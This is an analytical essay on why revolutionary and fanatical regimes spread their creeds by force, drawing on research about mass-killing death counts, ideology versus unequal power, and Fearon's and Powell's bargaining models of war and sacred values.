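Lenin had similar hopes for Russia's revolution. Before he took power, he said he would use it to incite rebellion among the oppressed peoples and the workers of Europe, according to a note in Walt's *Revolution and War* (1992). In 1919 his government founded the Communist International, or Comintern, to direct communist parties around the world. It mostly failed to spread revolution. A soviet republic in Hungary lasted 133 days, Polish workers did not rise to welcome the Red Army in 1920, and a planned German revolution collapsed in 1923. In 1939 the only communist states outside the Soviet Union were Mongolia and its tiny neighbor Tuva. Stalin dissolved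 the Comintern in 1943 to reassure his wartime allies. The Red Army then installed communist governments across much of Eastern Europe, although communists in Yugoslavia and China won power largely by themselves.

According to Ram (2007), in *Exporting Iran's Islamic revolution*, Iran's leaders after 1979 wanted Muslims everywhere to overthrow their governments and found Islamic republics, and they wanted to restore the unity of the worldwide Muslim community. Ram adds that their actual calculations were more complicated, because they also cared about preserving Iran as a nation. *Revolution and Foreign Policy of Iran* (Dehghani Firoozabadi and Assadi, 2013) explains Iran's foreign policy in the first decade as a defensive attempt to create a region in which the revolution could survive.

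The attempt helped bring on the kind of attack it was supposed to prevent. Iran's propaganda and subversion among Iraqi Shiites contributed to Saddam Hussein's decision to invade in 1980, according to The National Interest's *All the Ayatollah's Men*. By June 1982 Iran had essentially driven the Iraqis out. Ayatollah Khomeini could have had a cease-fire and generous reparations, but he chose to invade Iraq. The war lasted until 1988, when he accepted a cease-fire, which he compared to drinking poison. The border was roughly where it had been at the start. Iran had more success with local partners. *Iran, Revolution, and Proxy Wars* describes how it used Shiite militias to build a sphere of influence across several countries.

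### How often states impose their systems on others

These cases are famous partly because they were so violent, so we can't judge from them how common such behavior is. *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (Owen, 2002) lists 198 cases between 1555 and 2000, almost one every two years, in which a state used force to promote particular domestic institutions in another state. States usually promoted their own institutions, did so repeatedly, and picked targets that were both strategically important and already unstable.

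Owen's later book, *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010), starts in 1510 and counts more than 200 cases. Most fall into three periods, which *Review Essay on John M. Owen* (Haas 2012) dates to 1520 to 1650, 1770 to 1850, and 1917 to the present. Catholics fought Protestants in the first, monarchists fought republicans in the second, and communists, fascists and liberals have fought one another in the third. The governments responsible include liberal democracies as well as monarchies and dictatorships. In *The Ideas-Power Nexus*, Owen writes that they acted both because they believed it was right and because they believed it was in their interests.

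The two motives are hard to separate. If Catholics in a neighboring country might help a Catholic enemy, a Protestant ruler has a practical reason to put Protestants in charge there, whether or not he cares about anyone's salvation. Owen found that forcible promotion was most common when ideological tension and insecurity were both high. But a list of interventions leaves out cases where a state had the same motives and held back, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a given creed is to lead to an invasion. Haas also asked how strong a state's interest in power has to be before it outweighs ideology. He pointed out that Russia's tsars put off an alliance with republican France for years, despite its obvious military advantages, because they feared the influence of republican ideas at home.

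Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, compared a small number of major revolutions in detail to find out why revolutions so often lead to war. War reached revolutionary France in 1792, Russia in 1918, China in 1950 and Iran in 1980 (University of Chicago Magazine, 1996). Mexico and Cuba came close to war with the United States after their revolutions but avoided a full-scale conflict. Walt argued that a revolution makes it hard to tell how strong a country is. The new government and its neighbors then exaggerate each other's hostility, while each believes the other is weak enough to defeat. Walt called this a "bizarre combination of optimism and paranoia". He found that both sides are usually wrong about the other's weakness, because revolutions are generally harder to export, and harder to reverse, than either side expects.

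Walt's account helps explain why the years just after a revolution are so dangerous, but it is less useful for explaining why some revolutionary governments fight and others don't. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, compared revolutions by the kind of government they produced and found that those ending in personalist dictatorships were significantly more likely than the others to lead to international conflict. In a personalist dictatorship, no party, army or court is strong enough to restrain or punish the leader. Revolutions generally tend to bring aggressive, risk-tolerant people to power, and Colgan and Weeks argue that such leaders do the most damage when nobody can restrain them.

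### Exhaustion and settlement

Wars of religion in Europe ended without either side persuading the other. In 1555, after decades of conflict, the princes of the Holy Roman Empire agreed at Augsburg that each of them could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his own territory. Subjects who disagreed with his choice could sell their property and leave. The emperor, Charles V, had spent much of his reign trying to restore a single faith. He left the negotiations to his brother Ferdinand to avoid responsibility for the compromise, and soon abdicated.

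The peace lasted a little over sixty years, but it had two serious flaws. It left out Calvinists, whose faith spread quickly after 1555, and it made each prince's private beliefs a political prize, because a prince who converted could take a whole territory with him. The Palatinate, on the Rhine, switched between Lutheranism and Calvinism several times in thirty years. Such disputes helped bring on the Thirty Years' War, which killed perhaps a fifth of the Empire's people.

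The Peace of Westphalia corrected both flaws in 1648. It included Calvinists, and for most of the Empire it fixed the public practice of religion as it had stood in 1624. A prince could still convert, but he could no longer make his subjects convert with him, so there was much less reason to fight over his beliefs. In the Empire's parliament, Protestants and Catholics would now settle religious questions by agreement between the two groups, so neither could outvote the other. Pope Innocent X declared the religious terms void, but the Catholic powers ignored him. Catholic France had already been fighting on the same side as Protestant Sweden since 1635.

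Each church still claimed to be the true faith for everyone, but within the Empire its members had given up hope of enforcing that claim without suffering more than they could bear. In Owen's account, as Haas describes it, ideological conflicts can end in two ways. Rulers may stop fearing subversion, so that their differences remain but matter less, or the rival creeds may converge. The Empire's case fits the first. Haas warns that trying to bring about convergence is dangerous, since a government that tries to convert its rival makes itself safer only by threatening the rival's existence.

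The Soviet Union went through a similar change, though not because of a treaty. In 1918 Lenin persuaded his party to accept the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, which gave up vast territories to Germany, because he thought the government was too weak to keep fighting. After the German revolution failed in 1923, Stalin argued that the Soviet Union could build "socialism in one country" without waiting for revolutions elsewhere. But he didn't say the rest of the world could stay capitalist forever, and when he had the opportunity, in 1939 and 1940, he annexed eastern Poland and the Baltic states.

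Nikita Khrushchev went further in 1956, telling a party congress that war with the capitalist countries was no longer inevitable and that the two systems could coexist peacefully. This was an important change of doctrine in a world with hydrogen bombs. But he still expected communism to win the competition, and Soviet governments continued to arm revolutionaries abroad. In all of these cases, weakness or fear led the leaders to act differently long before it affected their goals.

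### Whether other states tame revolutionaries

Some scholars of international relations think that revolutionary states eventually come to behave like other states because they have to live among them, a process they call socialization. A new regime needs trade, loans and allies, and other governments can withhold them until it stops stirring up rebellions abroad. The Bolsheviks, for example, got a trade agreement with Britain in 1921 by promising to refrain from hostile propaganda. Mao received Richard Nixon in 1972, while the Cultural Revolution was still going on, because he was more worried about the Soviet Union than about American capitalism.

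Iran is the most disputed case. *All the Ayatollah's Men*, a National Interest article written some thirty years after the revolution, argues that Iran's leaders still followed much of Khomeini's vision even where it hurt the country's other interests, whereas China and Vietnam had become pragmatic by then. It attributes the difference to religion, since it is easier to become an ex-Marxist than an ex-Shiite. *The attenuation of revolutionary foreign policy* (2015) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that Iran no longer tried to spread revolution and that its neighbors now feared its power more than its example. The disagreement is partly about what counts as exporting a revolution. Iran armed militias in several countries throughout this period, but opposition movements elsewhere had largely stopped seeing it as a model to copy.

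A regime's refusal to compromise is hard to explain by religion alone, because religious rulers have often compromised. The Catholic princes who made peace with Protestants at Westphalia believed that heresy led to hell. It may matter more whether a regime's leaders depend on a committed minority at home who would see compromise as a betrayal, as leaders of secular regimes can too.

The Islamic State, which seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, looked like a harder test of whether revolutionary states change over time. Its leaders said they wanted to impose Islamic law worldwide, but they also set up taxes and schools, as Walt observed in Foreign Affairs' *ISIS as Revolutionary State*. He suggested that if the group survived, the United States should contain it and wait for it to change as earlier revolutionary states had. Georgia Tech's *Why the Islamic State won't become a normal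 state* (2015) argued that it would not become a normal state. The disagreement was never resolved, because an American-led coalition and its local allies took the last of the group's territory in 2019.

The evidence for socialization, the idea that pressure from other states moderates revolutionary regimes, is biased toward regimes that survived. Nazi Germany became more aggressive as it grew stronger, and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge kept attacking Vietnam until the Vietnamese army overthrew them. Neither regime lasted long enough to moderate. If we only look at revolutionary states that survived for decades, most will seem to have learned moderation, since many of those that didn't are gone. Whether a regime moderated or was destroyed, the pressure came from other states strong enough to apply it, and a regime with no serious rivals would face much less.

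### The people whom every creed has needed

Armed expansion needs people willing to fight. In February 1793 the Convention ordered a levy of 300,000 men, and peasants in the Vendée, in western France, rose up against it. The government then had to fight its own citizens as well as most of Europe. By 1988 Iran was running short of volunteers for the front, which helps explain why Khomeini accepted the cease-fire.

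Spreading a creed by force also takes money. Philip II of Spain, who saw himself as the defender of Catholicism, defaulted on his debts several times, and in 1576 his unpaid soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp, a city in his own territory. Oil-exporting states may show what happens when a government depends less on its taxpayers. Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, reports that these states get into militarized disputes at a much higher rate on average than other states, and argues that the danger comes mainly from those with revolutionary governments. A leader with oil money can buy support or do without it, and so can take bigger risks abroad.

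Conquerors have rarely succeeded without local allies either. Hernán Cortés had only several hundred Spaniards when he first marched on the Aztec capital, and he later took it with the help of tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others who had their own reasons to hate the Aztecs. Khomeini hoped that Iraq's Shiite majority would welcome his troops, but most Iraqi Shiites in the army fought for Iraq. Liberal creeds have faced similar resistance. Haas mentions reformers in the Middle East who turned down American support because they thought it would hurt their cause. Nationalism has probably stopped more universal creeds than any counterargument has, since even people who share a foreign power's beliefs often don't want to take orders from it.

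A dictator can chohis successor but can't control him from the grave, which is one reason revolutionary regimes have often softened in the second generation. They can still last a long time. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II* describes research by Jean Lachapelle and colleagues, who found that revolutionary autocracies have lasted nearly 40 years on average, compared with 15 for other autocracies. But a party can stay in power after its leader dies and still abandon his policies. Khrushchev, for example, served Stalin loyally for decades but denounced him less than three years after his funeral.

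## Whether ideology or unequal power does the harm

People who killed for a creed usually had more soldiers or better weapons than their victims, so it is hard to tell whether the creed or the military advantage did more of the harm. The answer affects whether to focus on keeping powerful AI away from fanatics or on preventing anyone from gaining too much power over others.

### Counting deaths since 1800

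*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes the main statistical case against ideology. Althaus and his co-authors found 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst killed 181 million. They think fanatical ideology was a major driver of eight of these ten, including the Taiping Rebellion, in which the followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought China's Qing dynasty. They attribute the other two, King Leopold's Congo and the First World War, mainly to greed and to competition between great powers.

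They call fanaticism a "major driver", meaning only that it was one of the handful of most important causes. Other causes include economic collapse, struggles for power and the personalities of leaders. They think fanaticism was plausibly the single most important cause of some atrocities, especially the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution.

They also sorted the deaths by who caused them, this time using only events that killed more than 500,000 people. Fanatical actors caused 174 million of these 253 million deaths, or 69%, and non-fanatical actors caused 40 million, or 16%. The rest fit neither group neatly. Democracies caused less than 3%. But if a fanatical government kills people to take their land, those deaths still count toward the 69%, so that figure doesn't estimate how many people would have lived if nobody had been a fanatic.

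The authors counted only intentional killing because they want to predict what people would do with much better technology. A civilization that can easily prevent hunger and disease will mostly suffer harms that someone intends. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They left out the famines in British India and under Mao, which each killed up to about 30 million people. Adding 30 million deaths for each would lower the fanatical share to about 56%, or to about 65% if Mao's famine counts as fanatical.

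So fanatics would still be responsible for most of the deaths, but the focus on intent understates the harm done by unequal power. It tends to leave out, for example, a ruler who lets a conquered people starve because he doesn't care about them. The starting date has a similar effect. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed over 15 million people, but mostly before 1800, and the Mongol conquests and most of the conquest of the Americas also came earlier.

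The "eight of ten" count depends on how events are divided into entries. The Second World War appears as three entries. If we merge them, six fanatical atrocities and two others remain, and the next two on the list move up, so the count could be anywhere from six to eight. Adjusting for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven. The 69% figure is less sensitive to how entries are divided, because merging them doesn't change how many people died.

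The fanatical share is more sensitive to judgments about motive. It would fall below half if about 48 million deaths moved to another category, and the Second World War alone killed more. No plausible explanation of the Holocaust leaves out Nazi ideology, but one could argue that Germany's resentment after 1918 would have led to another war anyway, or that Japan was mostly fighting for an empire.

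### How many people hold fanatical views

Althaus and his co-authors reached their estimate of 500 million to 1 billion fanatics, or 6–12% of humanity, by adding up four groups and allowing for overlap.

| Group | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 200–250 million | US polls on religion and law; a 2008–09 survey in 19 African countries on violence against civilians |
| Muslims | About 400 million | A 2013 survey in 39 countries on the death penalty for leaving Islam and on suicide bombing |
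| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million | Very little clear data |
| Communists and others on the far left | 5–50 million | A guess that 5–25% of the Chinese Communist Party's members are true believers |

Using a different survey question would change the total a lot. About 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam, but only about 150 million think suicide bombing in defense of Islam is sometimes or often justified. The US and African figures account for about 150 million Christians, and no survey is cited for the other 50 to 100 million. Most of the surveys are 10 to 20 years old. In a poll, people may also endorse violence they would never commit, or hide views they know are shameful.

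As a check, the authors cite Gallup data from 2008–2010, which suggest that some 760 million adults think attacks on civilians by individuals or small groups are sometimes justified. That number falls within their range, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because someone might accept such attacks against a foreign occupier, for example, without being certain of any doctrine.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show how much harm ideology does. Almost none of these people will ever kill anyone. The three governments that the paper classifies as clearly fanatical rule about 2% of the world's population and produce 0.5% of its GDP. If fanatics are this common and mass killing is this rare, fanatics must usually lack the means or the will to kill.

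### Conquerors who killed because they could

One reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that a magic wand that abolished fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. *Mongol Genocides of the Thirteenth Century* notes that people have often called the Mongol conquests genocide because of the scale of the killing. Yet the Mongols tolerated their subjects' religions. The reader thinks they simply wanted an empire and had found an extremely effective way of fighting.

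The reader explained European colonialism in the same way. Colonizers had far better weapons than the people whose land they wanted, and would have taken it even without a theory of race or a duty to spread Christianity. On this view, unequal power causes the harm, which would be just as great without the ideology. The remedy is therefore to give people enough power to fight back against anyone who threatens them.

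The political scientist R. J. Rummel made an academic version of this argument about power within states. *Democide in Totalitarian States*, which uses his word for a government's murder of any person or people, lists a related article of his called "Power kills". Rummel thought that governments murder more people the less anyone can restrain them. This might explain the crimes of totalitarian states without giving ideology the main role, since those states had removed every restraint.

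One reply is that Genghis Khan may have been partly religious too. Some scholars think he came to believe that heaven had given him a right to rule the world, and that he treated anyone who denied it as an enemy. But a conqueror who has already won a great deal has an obvious reason to adopt such a belief, so the belief may have been more a result of his victories than a cause of them.

A better objection is that some killing weakens the killers. Leader Maynard (*Ideology and Mass Killing*, 2022) points out that Stalin's purge left the Red Army desperately weak when the Nazis invaded four years later. In Guatemala, the army massacred Maya communities, which drove many survivors to join the guerrillas it was trying to defeat. Greed and ambition don't easily explain such decisions. Even the reader who proposed the wand blamed ideology for Stalin's purges, calling them useless and self-destructive.

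Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, tried to separate the causes statistically. The study covers atrocities since 1800 that killed at least 1,000 people, including famines that governments willfully neglected. After controlling for factors including differences in technology and population, Eswaran found that more people died when killers and victims had different religions. Ethnic differences were associated with more deaths only when the killers targeted a particular group. More people also died in settler colonies, especially after 1945.

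These results give some support to both sides, but they are correlations, and they mostly concern how many people died once an atrocity had begun, not what caused it. Democracy was generally correlated with fewer deaths, but not after the Second World War, so democracies look less harmless than they do from the figure of under 3% alone.

### Who holds the power

Althaus and his co-authors think unequal power may prevent harm rather than cause it. Costly wars are more likely between rivals of similar strength, because a much weaker side tends to submit or lose quickly. Their example is the period from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any rival and wars between states were rare. They conclude that the values of whoever has overwhelming power matter most. A dominant liberal democracy may keep the peace, while a fanatical state in the same position may commit genocide.

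A simple model shows why fighting might decrease when one side is much stronger. Eswaran adapts economist Gordon Tullock's standard model of conflict, in which two sides compete for land worth Z, and each unit of the stronger side's effort is as effective as θ units of the weaker side's. In the standard version, if both sides want the land equally, each puts in effort worth Zθ/(1+θ)², and the stronger side wins with probability θ/(1+θ). When they are equally strong (θ = 1), their combined effort is worth half as much as the land. When θ = 9, it is worth only 18% as much, and the stronger side wins nine times out of ten.

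But the model leaves out what the winner does to the losers afterward. Most victims of mass killings can't fight back, so a massacre can follow even a short war. American dominance also didn't prevent the murder of over half a million people in Rwanda in 1994. Nor does the American example separate the effect of values from the effect of limits on power. Elections, courts and a free press divided power at home, while Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons made some uses of force abroad too dangerous. We can't infer from it how a liberal government would behave without such limits. The record of colonial rule is discouraging, since governments that answered to voters at home often treated people without a vote brutally.

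The reader who proposed the wand also replied that values drift. A powerful state or AI that is benevolent now may not stay that way, and nobody knows how to guarantee that it will. Other people could correct it only if they had power over it, meaning they could influence it against its will. So anyone who wants the powerful to stay benevolent has to keep power spread out.

This argument is convincing against anyone who would trust a single benevolent ruler forever. But spreading power would also give fanatics a share of it, and some of them might have weapons that could kill millions of people. Unequal power has also sometimes done good. Britain could seize slave ships for decades only because no other navy could stop it. The reader accepted that competition needs some inequality, and suggested that moderate differences in power are probably best. Advanced AI is worrying because those differences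 may not stay moderate.

### The killings in Indonesia

On the night of September 30, 1965, a group of Indonesian officers and soldiers kidnapped several generals, and six generals died. General Suharto blamed the Indonesian Communist Party, which had about three million members but no army. Over the next several months, soldiers and civilian militias killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, most of them unarmed communists or suspected communists. Western governments encouraged the army, and the American embassy gave it lists of party members. Suharto then ruled Indonesia for three decades.

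Some critics see this as evidence against liberalism, because the United States presented liberal democracy as a system that would free everyone and still helped an army commit mass murder. Defenders of liberalism blame fanatical anti-communism, whose adherents saw the Cold War as a struggle between good and evil that justified almost anything. In their view, liberal principles explain why the killings were wrong.

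Liberal universalism poorly explains what the killers wanted, since Suharto and his allies had no plans for a liberal democracy. It doesn't explain American policy very well either, because the United States also helped overthrow elected governments in other countries when it thought they might lean toward communism. A government that mainly wanted everyone to live under liberal rules would have been more reluctant to do that.

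But liberals can't simply dismiss the case. Defenders point out that American officials hid much of what they did, which suggests they knew it went against their country's principles. The killings themselves were not secret, though. In 1966 *Time* magazine reported on the massacres and described the communists' defeat as the West's best news in Asia for years. People who believed they were defending freedom everywhere could see hundreds of thousands of deaths as progress. A free press and an elected Congress did little to stop American support.

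The army's power mattered as well. Many of the killers were Muslims in Java and Hindus in Bali, but the army encouraged and helped to organize the militias in both places. The worst killing in Bali began only after army commandos arrived in December. The victims had almost no means of defending themselves.

The case also shows how easily "fanaticism" can expand to cover nearly any massacre if we infer it from what the organizers say. Most people who organize mass killing describe their victims as evil and the violence as necessary. Leader Maynard's account fits Indonesia better. He argues that mass killing usually grows out of ordinary ideas about security, which hardliners take to extremes. They portray civilians as dangerous criminals, praise killing them as a duty, and insist there is no alternative.

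On this account, beliefs matter a great deal, because less extreme leaders facing the same crisis would almost always respond less violently. But the beliefs needn't include any plan for how the whole world should live. If Leader Maynard is right, a universalizing ideology is only one danger among many, and a frightened nationalist with powerful AI could be as deadly as someone who wants to remake the world.

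### What would separate the explanations

One useful test is whether victims could save themselves by submitting. The Mongols often spared cities that surrendered promptly, as we would expect from conquerors who wanted taxes and soldiers. The Nazis murdered even Jews who obeyed every order. But the test can mislead, because settlers who wanted land and had no use for the people living on it might keep killing them after they surrendered, without any ideological reason.

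Another test is to look for a regime whose beliefs changed while its power didn't. After Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet government had more powerful weapons than ever but killed far fewer of its own people. Either ideology or power could explain the change, because Stalin's successors held a milder version of the same doctrine and also shared power among themselves more than Stalin ever had.

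Existing counts can't be used to separate the effects of ideology and power, because they mostly start from cases where the killing had already happened. Researchers could learn more by including crises in which nobody committed a massacre. Leader Maynard cites research showing that states have targeted civilians in only a fifth to a third of wars. A good study would have raters who didn't know how each crisis ended judge leaders' beliefs from what they had said and written before it. It would separately measure how much stronger the leaders were than their potential victims. If fanatics killed more often than other leaders with the same advantage, that would be evidence that ideology matters in its own right. If leaders of every kind killed more as their advantage grew, power would look more important. If the gap between fanatics and other leaders also widened as their advantage grew, AI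 would make ideology matter more than it does now.

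## Bargaining when values are not negotiable

War destroys things that both sides want, so even bitter enemies usually have some deal available that each would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this as the central puzzle about war. He thought an explanation of war must show why a leader who expects to gain by fighting couldn't get about as much by negotiating. One possible explanation is that some people refuse to bargain over some of their values, and Fearon's model helps show when that explanation works.

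### Why there is usually a deal

Two states, A and B, both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and whoever wins, A loses c_A and B loses c_B from the fighting. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A will accept any share above p − c_A, and B will let A have any share below p + c_B. The gap between these two numbers is c_A + c_B, so there is room for a deal as long as fighting causes losses.

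Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both sides, however much they hate each other. For example, if A takes 0.6, each side gets 0.1 more than it could expect from fighting.

The model measures costs relative to the value of the territory, so the same number of deaths counts for less when people care more about winning it. If both sides came to value the territory ten times as much, their costs would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and only shares between 0.59 and 0.61 would be better than war for both. Caring more would not by itself rule out a peaceful deal, but a small mistake in the negotiations could lead the two sides to miss it.

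Fearon also assumed that the two sides can divide the prize in any proportion, that there is a true probability of victory for them to agree on, and that they don't enjoy gambling with their own survival. He thought Hitler might have been an exception to the last assumption.

### How the deal can disappear

The prize may be something that only one side can have, such as a throne or a shrine. A's share must then be 0 or 1, both outside the range of 0.5 to 0.7. Both sides would rather fight than get nothing. But A would give up the prize if war did it more than 0.6 in damage, and B would do so if its damage exceeded 0.4. An indivisible issue leads to war only when both sides think the damage from war would be small compared with the value of the prize, but people who believe their salvation depends on a shrine may think this of almost any war.

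Fearon doubted that many issues are indivisible. States can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Fearon suspected that when leaders say something can't be divided, the reason is usually domestic politics. Princes once traded provinces freely, but nationalism made this much harder for their successors.

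A deal can also become impossible because one side wants to fight. Suppose A values the fighting itself at 0.15 after subtracting its own costs of war. War is then worth 0.75 to A, which will demand at least that much, while B still won't concede more than 0.7. A's liking for war rules out a deal only if it outweighs B's costs as well as A's own. If the 0.15 were measured before subtracting A's costs of 0.1, the net value of fighting would be only 0.05. A would then settle for 0.65, and peace would still be possible.

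Some people do seem to want war in this way. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites Japanese soldiers who saw death for the emperor as the highest honor, and the tens of thousands of volunteers from more than eighty countries who went to Syria to join the Islamic State. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* studied young Israeli Jews and found that support for violence had more to do with justice and meaning than with what the violence would achieve. But such enthusiasm often fades as casualties rise, as it did in Iran's war with Iraq.

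Finally, A may be wrong about its chances. If it believes it has a 0.9 chance of winning, it expects 0.8 from war and will turn down the 0.7 B might offer. With these costs, the two sides can't reach a deal if A overestimates its chances by more than 0.2. Any government can make this mistake, but one that thinks God or history is on its side may be especially prone to it. In 2014 the Islamic State, with a budget of perhaps $2 billion, fought a coalition backed by a country that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its military.

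Fearon pointed out that two rational governments with the same information would agree about each side's odds of winning a war. They may disagree because each has military secrets, and they can't settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, since each gains by exaggerating its strength. Fighting reveals much of this information. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) cites Fearon's later observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well. Overconfidence is therefore a better explanation for why wars start than for why some last for decades.

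### Powell's reply about indivisible prizes

Powell argued that there is always a deal both sides prefer to a destructive war, even when nobody can divide the prize. War over a shrine is in effect a lottery that also does great damage. If A and B drew lots instead, with a 0.6 chance for A, the draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is 0.1 more than each would expect from war.

Whoever loses the draw gets nothing, but could still expect something from a war (0.5 for A, 0.3 for B). Either loser would be tempted to fight, and since both sides can foresee this, the draw is pointless. Powell compares it to arbitration between two companies, which saves them legal fees only if the loser can't go to court afterward. He argues that indivisible issues are really commitment problems, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because neither can trust the other to keep it.

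The argument assumes that both sides lose something by fighting, so it doesn't help with a government that wants to fight. It also assumes that people care only about who ends up with the prize. A believer might accept a 40% chance of losing a holy city in battle but refuse a 40% chance of losing it in a draw, because entering the draw would mean agreeing in advance to give the city up if he lost, whereas in battle he could do everything possible to save it. If A counted that agreement as a loss of more than 0.1, it would prefer war to the draw, even if the result were sure to be enforced.

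Commitment problems can also cause wars over things that are easy to divide, even when neither side is fanatical. Suppose A's chance of winning a war against B will soon rise by Δ. A can promise not to take advantage of this, but B has no way to enforce the promise. In Powell's model, if both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, B will attack now whenever Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where d is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, B attacks when it expects A's chances to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

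Powell thought that commitment problems explained why Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. This is odd under the simplest models, in which a government that knows exactly what its rival wants always prefers to concede, however large the demand, because conceding avoids the losses of a war. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, Halifax could see no way of accommodating him. Giving Hitler more land would also have made Germany stronger when it made its next demand.

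### Threats and promises

Most threats of war are hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt whoever made them. A ruler who thinks his enemies deserve to die and cares little about his own side's losses doesn't have this problem. His promises are harder to believe, because keeping them would mean helping people he considers evil, and he thinks lying to them is justified if it serves the cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls this combination "differential commitment credibility". Such a ruler can frighten other governments into concessions, but he can't easily offer them peace in return, because they can't be sure he won't demand more.

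The paper gives two examples. Finland went to war with the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it couldn't trust Stalin to stop at the territory he was asking for, and Hitler broke his pact with Stalin in 1941. Neither example is clear-cut. A small country has reason to distrust a huge neighbor's promises, whatever its ideology. And Stalin seems to have trusted Hitler too much, since he dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade.

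A sacred value can make a promise easier to believe. Under the traditional code of the Pashtuns, who live along the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, a host must protect his guest even at the risk of his own life. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, doubted that a reward of $50 million would persuade even the poorest Pashtun who knew where Osama bin Laden was to give him up. A guest can trust such a host more than someone who keeps promises only when it benefits him. The danger comes from creeds whose duties don't extend to outsiders.

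### What happens when someone offers money

Fearon's usual remedy for a prize that can't be divided is to compensate whoever gives it up. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this on 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Each person read one hypothetical peace deal. A third read a deal that required a painful compromise, another third read the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. The table gives one example for each group. All three deals also created a Palestinian state next to Israel.

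| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
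| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

All the participants opposed the compromises, but some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify one. The researchers called this group moral absolutists. It included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

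The added benefit made the other participants less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would expect, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The absolutists reacted this way whether the benefit was money or a life of peace and prosperity.

The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters. The researchers had chosen concessions that added little or nothing practical to each deal, and participants didn't become more confident that the deal would succeed. The absolutists seem to have cared that the other side was also giving up something sacred.

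People lose nothing by turning down an imaginary billion dollars, so the experiments may exaggerate how they would respond to a real offer. People who are less angry about a deal may also still reject it. But Atran and Axelrod heard similar answers from political leaders in 2007. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, said no to peace without a right of return, and when Atran and Axelrod added American aid to the offer, he said "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He said an apology from Israel would be important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost their houses and land. When they asked Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, about a two-state solution in return for recognition by all the major Palestinian factions, he said "OK". He then asked for new Palestinian textbooks and a border that would put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired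 missiles.

For these leaders, a symbolic concession could start a negotiation, but they would still want something practical by the end. West Germany's reparations to Israel followed this pattern. Israel badly needed money in 1951 but refused to discuss any until Germany publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's speech that September greatly understated how many Germans had gone along with the Nazis, but it was enough for talks to begin. According to an account of this research published by Library of Social Science (2016), people seem unwilling to trade sacred values for material things, but holding such values doesn't make them oppose every compromise.

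Some people reject symbolic concessions too. *What Sustains Wars* quotes Ramadan Shallah, the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, who told Atran and Axelrod in 2009 that he would never accept the existence of a state of Israel. The more hopeful recent evidence comes from people far from the fighting. *Appeals to shared suffering in the context of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (Reinhardt and Whitehouse, 2025) reports that a politician's speech about the suffering of both peoples increased trust among 159 Muslim and Jewish Americans, and that some of the effect lasted at least three days.

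### Religious civil wars

If sacred values make bargaining harder, wars over religious demands should be harder to settle. Svensson (2007), in *Fighting with Faith*, examined every government-rebel pair in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2003. Pairs in which either side had made explicitly religious demands were significantly less likely to negotiate an end to their conflict. Whether the two sides belonged to different religions made no difference. This fits the theory well, because a Christian government and a Muslim rebel group may be fighting over oil or autonomy, which they can divide.

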